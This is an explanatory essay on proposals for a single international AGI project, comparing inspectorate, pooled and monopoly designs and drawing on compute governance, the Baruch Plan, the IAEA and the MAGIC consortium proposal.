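# Proposals for a single international AGI project or consortium

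## What a single international AGI project is, and how to test one

A single international AGI project is a body through which several countries would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do essentially all economically useful cognitive work that people do. Researchers, company leaders and campaigners have proposed such projects since 2017. The proposals range from one laboratory for the whole world, with everyone else banned from building AGI, to a few countries pooling money and chips without restricting their rivals. They draw their precedents mostly from the decades after the Second World War: CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory founded in 1954; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites; the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy; and Intelsat,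 through which governments jointly ran a worldwide satellite communications system. Many of the plans also cover superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking.

These plans address a problem that begins with competition among the companies, most of them American or Chinese, that build frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability of their time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a race in which each developer wants, or claims to want, to slow down and spend more on safety, but keeps going because a competitor would otherwise overtake it. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading developers, both favoured a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible.

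States face the same pressure, which formal models of an AI race also describe. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), AGI built without regard for safety is faster and easier to build than safe AGI, and officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of it rather than fall behind a rival. A government can use regulation to stop a race to the bottom within its borders, but stopping one between countries is much harder, and the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone.

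Besides an accident, people fear that whoever builds AGI first will gain too much power. The British think tank Chatham House observes that a few private laboratories already have disproportionate power over AI development. A government could take their place. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a project led by the United States, which would likely aim to reach AGI before the country's adversaries and so prevent authoritarian regimes from using it to seize power. Other governments would have reason to fear that the United States would use AGI to seize power itself.

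Supporters expect an international project to ease both fears. Finke reasons that a unified project, with no rival to outrun, could choose its own balance between capability and safety and be run more democratically. But it might also grow powerful compared with any single member state, which makes it an odd thing for states to want. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) deny that racing serves anyone's interest, partly because they doubt that the winner could dominate the losers completely. They argue that cooperation would bring most of the promised benefits at far less risk. If they are right, governments have less reason to race than they suppose, and an agreement well short of a joint laboratory might be enough.

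### Inspectorate, pooled project, monopoly

People who call for "a CERN for AI" or "an IAEA for AI" often mean different things by the same phrase. We can tell the proposals apart by asking who builds the AI and what everyone else may still do. An inspectorate checks what others build and builds nothing dangerous itself. In a pooled project, countries build AI together while others stay free to build their own. Under a monopoly, only one body may build AI above some level.

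Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, provide the materials for this separation. They start from functions. Four concern research and its spread: supporting safety research, building consensus on risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and models. They then group the functions into four possible institutions:

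- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. Its precedents include the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire advanced systems and spread access to them, somewhat as Gavi does with vaccines.
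- An AI Safety Project would gather researchers and computing power for work on safety. Its models are CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment.

This scheme uses CERN as the model for safety research and assigns the development of frontier AI to another institution. Chatham House likewise discusses a CERN for AI mainly as a safety laboratory, which would probably not control the most capable systems and would depend on companies for information about them. A proposal that uses CERN's name for a body that builds AGI differs from both.

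None of the four institutions is a monopoly. To create one, a designer would have to combine frontier AI development with compliance monitoring and control of inputs, then bar others from developing frontier AI. Ho and colleagues give examples of institutions that might merge, combining safety research with consensus-building or with access, but they keep the institution that develops AI separate from the one that enforces the rules. They also suggest a looser link, in which countries accept stricter regulation in return for access to the Collaborative's technology. A country that refused would lose that access but could still develop its own frontier AI.

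| Design | Who builds frontier models | What outsiders may do | Main functions, from the list of Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Companies and states | Build, under rules and inspection | Set standards, monitor compliance, perhaps control inputs |
| Pooled project | The members together, and anyone else | Build freely | Develop frontier AI, distribute access |
| Monopoly | One body | Build only below the permitted level | Develop frontier AI, monitor compliance, control inputs |

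### Chips, data centres and FLOP counts

A ban on building does little unless someone can detect violations. In practice, that means monitoring training runs, the computations that produce models. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, measured in FLOP. It equals the number of chips, times the operations each chip actually completes per second, times the length of the run in seconds. A compute threshold is a training size, in FLOP, above which a rule or ban applies.

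*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. A large training run is detectable because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can withhold them. Computing power is easy to measure and report. Very few firms dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the supply of the lithography machines needed to make chips.

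Another reason to concentrate on training is that a regime that waits until a dangerous model exists has lost its easiest point of control. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Anyone who copies its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody has yet found a way to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy has been deleted.

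Under the regime that Barnett describes, states prohibit runs above the threshold and move all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. Devices there check that nobody uses the chips for a forbidden run, and officials track new chips from the factory onwards. States also restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and let other states verify all of these measures.

Research is on that list because a better algorithm reaches the same capability with fewer operations. In Barnett's survey, estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. Over three years, these compound to factors of 27 and 216,000, so a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 at the low estimate and, in theory, a single chip at the high one. Treaty drafters would have to set a compute threshold despite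 this uncertainty and keep lowering it. Inspectors would also have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, especially if developers learn to spread one run across many sites. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research itself to hold AI back for more than a few months, and that one way to enforce them is to keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work.

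Two findings partly ease this concern. Sastry and colleagues distinguish the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, which falls every year, from the cost of reaching the frontier, which rises as long as larger runs keep paying off. The few developers at the frontier should thus stay visible for longer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend on scale, with improvements by a factor of tens of thousands for the largest developers and far less for small ones. A small hidden cluster would therefore gain least from new methods, and a cap on compute might slow their discovery. Neither finding helps much if the danger lies at a fixed level of capability, since the cost of reaching that level keeps falling, even if slowly.

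### When large schemes fail

A system that registers chips, inspects data centres and questions researchers gives whoever runs it a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues count this among the main risks of governing AI through compute. They cite works including *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, for the charge that centralised power leads to poor economic decisions. Scott asked why so many well-intended plans to improve human life ended in disaster. His examples include Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian peasants into planned villages.

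His answer has four parts, all of which are necessary for a full disaster. The first is administrative simplification, in which officials reduce a complicated reality to categories they can record and manage from the centre. The second is what Scott calls high modernism, a faith that experts can redesign society on scientific lines. It has the prestige of science but not the doubt that scientists apply to their own ideas. The third is an authoritarian state willing and able to impose the plan by force. The fourth is a civil society too weak to resist, often after war, revolution or economic collapse.

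The book opens with a parable about forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony came to see forests as volumes of saleable timber, and then planted forests to match, replacing mixed woodland with rows of spruce. The first generation did well, largely because its roots followed the channels of the old hardwoods and fed on the soil they had left behind. The second generation had shallower roots and poorer soil. A rotation of trees takes decades, so the planners did not live to see what their plan had left out. Scott finds that factories also depend on things their official plans leave out. Workers can nearly halt production by following every rule to the letter, because production depends on informal knowledge that the rules neither record nor create.

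Scott does not oppose all planning. Public health and social security rest on the same simplifications, and in the chapter *Authoritarian High Modernism* he grants that a single urgent goal, such as winning a war, may require a plan. Many advocates of an AGI project would say they have such a goal. Scott also thinks large-scale capitalism simplifies and standardises as much as the state does, when that is profitable. *High Modernism made our world*, from the newsletter Programmable Mutter, extends the idea to Facebook and its ambition to build a world of shared connections on algorithms.

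### Three tests

Scott's conditions can be used to assess a project's charter, although his cases do not apply directly. He wrote about states that rearranged the lives of peasants and city-dwellers, whereas an AGI project would rearrange an industry. Most of its likely members also have working parliaments, courts and newspapers.

The first test, concentrated authority, comes from his authoritarian state. It measures how much power over advanced AI ends up with one body, one state or a few people. That depends on who can start or stop a training run, who holds the weights, who appoints the director, and who commands the force that would enforce a ban. A council whose members have equal votes may still have little real power if all the chips are in one member's territory.

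The test of confident master planning, which comes from simplification and high-modernist faith, is how much a plan fixes in advance on the assumption that its designers know enough. A compute threshold, like the forester's volume of timber, is a single number that stands for something much harder to measure. That is tolerable if the number is easy to revise. Barnett favours thresholds but admits that nobody knows what a system will be able to do before it is trained, or how much spread of hardware would be too much.

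The remaining test, exclusion of outsiders, covers which developers and countries a plan shuts out of development or decision-making. It draws on Scott's point about weak civil society and his complaint, in *Authoritarian High Modernism*, that a single planning authority replaces many sources of invention. Exclusion can deprive a project of knowledge as well as goodwill. Ho and colleagues worry that even a modest safety laboratory would draw researchers away from the companies that have the newest models, where they might study those models best. They also accept that a project may have to keep out states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, so a plan can fail this test deliberately and for good reason.

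One feature that counts in a design's favour is a pluralistic check, meaning a power held by someone other than the project's leaders to block, inspect, correct or compete with it. Scott names three barriers that have restrained high modernists in liberal democracies: a private sphere closed to officials, an economy too complex to run from the centre, and, most important, representative institutions. A technical counterpart would be chips that start a large computing run only after several parties have each given a cryptographic signature, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues, who describe the idea, recognise that it would stop any party from acting alone but give every party with a veto enormous power over what others may build.

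An exit option is a way for a member to leave, or for the whole arrangement to expire or be renegotiated. It follows from one of Scott's rules of thumb for planners, "Favor reversibility." Finke surveys several examples from arms control. The START treaty on nuclear arsenals ran for fifteen years and let either side withdraw on six months' notice. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United States and others still treat it as bound. For a limit on AI training, Finke recommends a five-year term, after which the parties would agree on conditions for relaxing the limit, extend it by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.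 If no country outside the agreement could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, because such clauses have a troubled record.

Even if its members can leave the treaty, a project cannot undo the training of a dangerous model, because nobody can verify that the weights have been deleted. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* advises leaders to keep the option of abandoning the rush to AGI if they learn that it cannot be done safely. That option therefore matters most before the decisive training run.

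These tests identify risks in a project's design, but they do not by themselves show that an alternative is safer. A monopoly may fail all three and still be preferable to an unrestrained race between companies or states, which would also concentrate authority if one of them won. Scott's preference for small, reversible steps does not settle the matter either, because, according to Barnett, some losses from waiting, such as the spread of better algorithms, are almost impossible to reverse. Choosing between a flawed project and no project requires estimating how likely the race is to end badly, and a project's charter contains no evidence on that.

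## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and the International Atomic Energy Agency

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that a single world authority take over every dangerous part of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, and talks at the United Nations reached an impasse in 1948. In 1957 governments founded a much weaker body, the IAEA, which leaves nuclear material with its owners. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) treats the 1946 proposal as a rare case in which influential people seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly on a technology.

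### A world authority that would own the mines

The American plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They first tried to design a system in which states would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check that they complied, but concluded unanimously that such a system could not work.

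Some of the consultants' reasons were technical. Many of the steps from uranium ore to a power station are also steps towards a bomb, so inspectors would often have to judge what an operator intended. A single plant that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the instruments. An agency that did no research would also fall behind, because its inspectors could not search for a factory that used a process unknown to them. The consultants gave even more weight to human problems. Able scientists would not want a job made up of policing and auditing, and foreigners who questioned a country's citizens would cause friction between governments. A state that suspected its neighbours of cheating would also have a strong motive to cheat.

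The consultants therefore proposed to outlaw uranium mining by anyone except an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and conduct all research on atomic explosives. An inspector who found anyone else mining uranium would not need evidence of their motives to establish a violation. The plan depended on the fact that nobody could release atomic energy on a large scale without uranium. Supporters of compute thresholds hope that AI chips will provide a similar bottleneck.

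States and companies would keep the work that the consultants considered safe, including medical tracers, small research reactors and power stations that burned "denatured" fuel, which was supposedly useless for bombs. The Authority's own plants would make this fuel, and would need to generate about one kilowatt for each kilowatt the stations produced, so roughly half of atomic power would belong to the monopoly and half would be open to competition. The consultants wanted the Authority to take over no more than security required, and they expected it to keep revising which work counted as safe as knowledge grew.

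*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also provided for the Authority's collapse. Because no United Nations guard could hold a plant against the country around it, the charter would spread plants and stockpiles among nations. A government that seized the facilities on its own soil would reveal its intentions, and its rivals would have similar ones to fall back on. That balance would take years to build. The report's chapter on the transition, reproduced by Atomic Archive, assured Americans that their country would keep such plants on its territory throughout, and would therefore be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down.

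### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and its monopoly on dangerous work. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he left more of the mining and refining to private industry. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had relied on transparency and cooperation to enforce the rules, as Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the episode notes. Baruch added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. Zaidi and Dafoe take this to include the possibility of atomic attack.

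Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto such penalties in the Security Council. Baruch demanded that they give up the veto on atomic matters. He argued that a country might have a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was operating and penalties were in place. Other countries would have to disclose their uranium resources near the start. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the process before giving up much itself. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had also left giving up the bombs until late in the process, so Baruch made an existing problem worse.

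Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with disarmament before inspection. His convention would ban atomic weapons, require states to destroy existing ones within three months of ratification, and leave each state to punish violations under its own laws, with the veto kept in place. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so it would have disarmed before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. According to *Atomic Energy Control*, a 1946 press report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, Gromyko argued that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. OSTI, the information office of the US Department of Energy, reports that he later refused to accept Baruch's proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

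The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which conducted the negotiations, had twelve members. On 30 December 1946 it adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little effect because the commission reported to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In June 1947 Gromyko proposed a system closer to what later became normal practice. Bertrand Goldschmidt, then a scientific adviser to the French delegation, described the proposal in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986). States would keep their mines and plants, and an international commission would inspect them periodically, check their accounts and investigate suspected violations. Gromyko still insisted that the ban on bombs take effect before the inspection treaty was concluded. The majority rejected the proposal in April 1948 by nine votes to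 two.

### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. One was that Stalin wanted a bomb. By their account, he was fully committed to the Soviet project after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors, and Gromyko remarked forty years later that Stalin would never have given up a bomb of his own. The archive collection introduced in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* fits this view, showing that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. The first Soviet reactor had started up six days before the December vote.

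American support was also shallow. Many officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to catch up quickly, but it tested a bomb in August 1949. Confidence in a long lead had made an agreement seem less urgent than it was, and a government ahead in AI could make the same mistake.

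The order of the steps was another obstacle. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, observed at the time that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were that the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking it to reveal both while the United States kept its bombs and air bases. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better schedule would have solved this, because inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet facilities to a preventive attack. That conflict between transparency and security did not depend on Stalin's character, so it could recur in negotiations over AI if a weaker power feared that opening its data centres would help a stronger one sabotage them.

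The veto received the most public attention but probably had the least practical importance. Critics including Acheson pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would break down anyway, and the other members could act without the Security Council. But the Soviet Union had made the veto a condition of joining the United Nations, and most members of the atomic commission leaned towards the United States. *Cold War to Code War*, by the AI regulation campaign group ControlAI, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. That is true of 1946 but incomplete, since Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to cede power to a body in which its rival had a dependable majority.

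Goldschmidt, who helped draft the rejection of the 1947 Soviet proposal, later wondered whether the West had missed an opportunity. He and the other Western experts were so attached to international ownership that they could not see the merits of periodic inspection. He thought further talks might have led to a treaty that left only two nuclear powers, each with a limited number of bombs. But he doubted that either would have renounced the bomb altogether, and he admitted that the Soviet leaders may have made the offer because they were sure the West would refuse it. Zaidi and Dafoe are more pessimistic about full international control, which they think would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or military parity between the United States and the Soviet Union.

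If so many things stood in the way, the plan's failure is weak evidence against its design. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case and an imperfect analogy. Private companies lead AI development, knowledge of it is widespread, and verification looks harder. Extra warheads lose much of their value once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops bringing an advantage. The atomic negotiators had also just seen two cities destroyed. In other respects the analogy may be too pessimistic. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought the great powers had less directly opposed interests than in 1946 and knew more about one another.

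### The IAEA inspects but does not own

The IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. It promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. It may inspect only where a state has agreed to inspection. Most of these agreements follow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Treaty members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection of all nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons but must negotiate disarmament in good faith.

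An IAEA inspection resembles an audit. The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check its records against their own measurements, take samples, and install seals and cameras. If the figures do not match and the state cannot explain why, the agency's Board of Governors can find it in breach and refer the case to the Security Council. The agency can cut off technical help or suspend a member's privileges, but it cannot enter a site by force. The Council decides on sanctions and military action, and the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies there.

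IAEA safeguards are better at checking what states declare than at finding what they hide. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a large secret enrichment programme. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, although each state decides whether to accept it. Goldschmidt points out that the Soviet plan of 1947 covered uranium mines, which the safeguards of his own day did not.

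Article X of the NPT also lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must tell the other members and the Security Council what those events are, but it does not need their approval.

North Korea obstructed inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later withdrew from it. It joined the treaty in 1985 and in 1992 admitted inspectors, whose samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency asked to examine two undeclared sites, North Korea refused and in March 1993 gave notice of withdrawal. It suspended that notice one day before the withdrawal took effect, then froze its plutonium programme under a 1994 agreement with the United States. After the agreement collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal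 with only one day's notice, counting the notice it had already served in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

The inspectors had caught the false declaration more than a decade before the test, so the failure was in enforcement. Oppenheimer's group had warned about such a case, in which a state controls dangerous plants and an outside body can only inspect them. If an international body had owned the plants, seizing them would have been a clear violation, but other states would still have had to decide how to respond.

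In 1948 Goldschmidt and his colleagues called it completely unrealistic to expect any nation to renounce atomic weapons without assurance that all others would be prevented from making them. He later noted that 127 countries without nuclear weapons had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) by February 1986, renouncing these weapons without that assurance.

### The tests applied to both

The world authority of 1946 and the IAEA concentrate power in different places.

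| | World authority of 1946 | IAEA and NPT |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated authority | One body runs all dangerous work; the United States keeps its bombs during the transition | The agency has little power; five states keep their bombs and can veto penalties |
| Confident master planning | Much fixed in advance, with a movable line between safe and dangerous work | Less fixed in advance; governments added powers after failures |
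| Exclusion of outsiders | Every state and company, from dangerous work | All but five members, from nuclear weapons |
| Pluralistic checks | United Nations oversight; plants spread among countries | State consent; Board of Governors; Security Council |
| Exit options | No withdrawal clause in Baruch's speech; spread plants limit the damage of a collapse | Withdrawal on three months' notice |

One side may in practice control a monopoly that is formally international. A Soviet adviser, the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, predicted in 1946 that the controlling organisation would "in reality" probably be American. The organisation's authority would also have depended on what its members were willing to do to a state that refused to join. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a 1949 book in which the military analyst George Eliot urged the United States to threaten to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic facilities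 unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also favoured threatening war. The American government did not follow this advice, partly because the public was tired of war and partly because the government had few bombs and poor information about targets.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report showed more of the doubt that James C. Scott found lacking in high modernists. It suggested an independent check on its proposed Authority, which would have to persuade a body such as the International Court before searching a suspicious site where it had no right of access. But some of the report's technical assumptions were wrong. Zaidi and Dafoe note that nobody can denature nuclear fuel in the way the report assumed, and Baruch warned in June 1946 that the public overestimated the method. The report also said that people might never reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on Earth.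 The United States tested a hydrogen bomb six years later, but the bomb still needed a fission explosion to set it off, so control of uranium would still have been useful.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report recognized that the boundary of safe work would move. It asked how the Atomic Development Authority could take an activity back from states once it proved dangerous, but gave no answer. By then, a country might depend on denatured fuel for its electricity. An AI treaty would face the same problem whenever it lowered a compute threshold below the size of models already in commercial use.

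Spreading the plants across countries is a more useful check, but it applies only partly to AGI. Data centres can be built in several countries so that no host controls all the computing power, though a host can still copy the model weights. Spreading the hardware would therefore protect members against a partner that wanted to train the next model alone, and would do much less against one that took the current model.

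### What "an IAEA for AI" means

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and place restrictions on deployment and security levels. Companies could begin by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them. Companies and open-source developers working below the threshold would not need licences or audits.

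The agency that Altman and his co-founders proposed would be an inspectorate, because companies would still build superintelligence. It would have more power than the real IAEA, which cannot decide how widely a country uses its reactors. It would also have to cover different countries. Copying the NPT arrangement would mean inspecting countries that had no frontier models and exempting the ones that did, which would miss most of the danger the co-founders had in mind.

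The founders also mentioned a project, set up by major governments, that many existing efforts could join, or an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability grows each year. The project would be a pooled one unless governments also banned work outside it, which the founders did not ask for. They thought that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work.

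Some campaigners for binding limits on AI want an inspectorate and regard a CERN for AI as a distraction. They argue that safety suffers mainly from a lack of enforcement and political will, which another research centre would not supply. A new public laboratory would probably trail the companies by two or three generations of models unless the companies paused. Merging the companies into one project would solve that problem, but the campaigners consider a merger much harder than founding an agency. They want governments to agree on red lines first, then create a body to verify compliance. This approach implies prohibitions and inspection, but no monopoly on developing AI that remains legal.

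The case for putting inspection first is plausible, but nuclear history supports it less clearly than its advocates suggest. The IAEA existed for eleven years before the main prohibition, the NPT, opened for signature. Inspectors would also need some kind of laboratory. Oppenheimer's group thought a body that only policed would soon fall behind the people it policed, and even the Soviet plan of 1947 gave its inspectors research facilities, though not for weapons. An AI inspectorate could meet this need by studying and testing models without training new frontier models.

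Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) similarly, though tentatively, suggests that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly. The IAEA's survival gives this some support. But governments got that partial system by letting the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, and a comparable bargain over AI would be worth little to anyone who thinks a single superintelligence in any country's hands could be catastrophic.

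The Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* proposes a global federal organisation, inspired by the 1946 offer to place all dangerous nuclear research, facilities and supply chains under international control. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, from which the coalition grew, would give this organisation a state-of-the-art AI laboratory. A treaty that closely followed the 1946 model would make the organisation a monopoly, which the laboratory alone would not do.

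The coalition hopes to avoid Baruch's failure by changing how the treaty is made. In *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, its president, Guerreschi, promises a more effective and inclusive process. Under the plan in the announcement, states would later join a group of diverse non-governmental organisations. The campaign has since concentrated on the United States and China, and Guerreschi describes an effort to reach about a dozen people who could persuade President Trump to lead a treaty together with China. The coalition has ten member organisations and more than forty advisers, but according to a fundraising page it had received only $70,000.

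A treaty led by the United States and China would address the most obvious obstacle of 1946, which was that the two strongest powers had not reached a deal. It could create a monopoly or merely let each country inspect the other's data centres. Either way, the countries the coalition first set out to gather would probably join late, on terms the United States and China had already settled.

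## MAGIC: one laboratory with a worldwide monopoly

In October 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* a laboratory that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. The states that joined would outlaw such work everywhere else. The three researchers were reviving the central idea of the Baruch Plan, that one international body should do all the dangerous work, and applying it to AI. Miotti, then head of governance and strategy at the AI company Conjecture, made the same case that year in TIME magazine, in *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*.

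MAGIC would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. It would have a monopoly on developing advanced models, but not on narrow systems such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud. It would design systems to be safe from the start instead of patching them afterwards, and its security would match that of the most closely guarded sites on Earth. Member states would support it through a treaty and share what it produced.

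Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that AGI has no agreed definition. Some people use the term for superintelligence, and others for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The ban would apply to training runs based on their size, so it would not depend on either definition.

### From cloud providers to chip factories

The proposal includes two compute thresholds. Above the lower one, the Frontier Threshold, developers would face closer monitoring, reporting duties and regular audits by their own governments. Above the higher one, the Horizon Threshold, training outside MAGIC would be illegal by default. The proposal suggests 10^24 FLOP for the Horizon Threshold but gives no figure for the Frontier Threshold. A month later, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presented a draft treaty with regulation from 10^21 FLOP and a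 ban from the same 10^24 FLOP.

A thousand H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chips in 2023, would reach the limit of 10^24 operations in about a month if each performed 4 × 10^14 a second, a realistic rate for training. The best models had already exceeded the limit. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the limit. Miotti's draft treaty would require states to prohibit developing, possessing or using systems above the limit, so GPT-4 would have become illegal.

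Enforcement would begin with cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. Each member state would order the providers on its territory to block training runs above the limit, and members would verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to need no new monitoring within each country, because providers already track the size of training runs for business reasons. That seems optimistic, since Google is both a cloud provider and a leading developer and would be enforcing the limit on itself. A customer might also divide a run among several providers, none of which would see its full size.

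The MAGIC paper therefore proposes that members track chips as well. In 2023 most buyers could acquire H100s without anyone recording where the chips went. Members would build a chip directory and would refuse to export AI chips, their designs and the equipment for making them to any state that stayed out or broke the rules. The agreement would then work almost like a worldwide ban, because states that never signed would struggle to get the hardware. The paper cites compute researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that fewer than a hundred actors, and probably about thirty, could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model. It predicts that this number will grow as chips become cheaper.

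They also expect algorithms to improve, so MAGIC would lower its threshold over time. How far depends on how fast efficiency improves, which Barnett puts at between 3 and 60 times a year. To hold outsiders to the capability that 10^24 FLOP produced in October 2023, members would now need a limit of about 4 × 10^22 FLOP at the low estimate, which 37 H100s can perform in a month. At the high estimate, the limit would be about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, which customs controls could not enforce because a single H100 can perform that much in about three hours.

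Leahy and Alfour report in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train, and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. The cost fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year over seven years, which is near the low end of the range, and part of the fall probably comes from cheaper chips. At that pace, a falling threshold looks enforceable for some years. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that it may eventually stop working. MAGIC would then need a monitoring agency alongside it, which they want to check that developers use the best available safety techniques.

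### Expanding only on proof

MAGIC's staff would begin by experimenting with models at the level of the largest that then existed, such as GPT-4. Their first goal would be a provably safe system that matched existing capability. If they succeeded, they would slowly build more capable systems. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

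The authors want this fresh start because nobody understands the internal computations of current models, and some of a model's abilities become known only after millions of people have used it. As alternative designs, they mention "Cognitive Emulations", which would imitate human reasoning to make a system's limits predictable, and the "Open Agency" model, which would separate a system's knowledge of the world from its planning and acting. The authors admit that they lack substantial empirical evidence for safer architectures. They are hopeful more generally because humans are themselves human-level systems and do not cause human extinction when acting alone.

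The MAGIC paper also predicts that safer designs will carry a "safety tax". A system with less computing power and no internet connection is less capable and harder to sell, so in a competitive market the unsafe version would win. This is a good reason to want fewer competitors.

The stopping rule is the most attractive part of the plan, because it does not oblige the laboratory to deliver AGI by any date. But Hausenloy and colleagues do not define what would count as proof or say who would judge it. The laboratory's staff would have an interest in going ahead, and so would member states that had given up their own frontier AI and were waiting for the benefits. A proof about a system at GPT-4's level might also be of little use for judging a larger one, if new abilities appear as unexpectedly as Hausenloy and colleagues believe.

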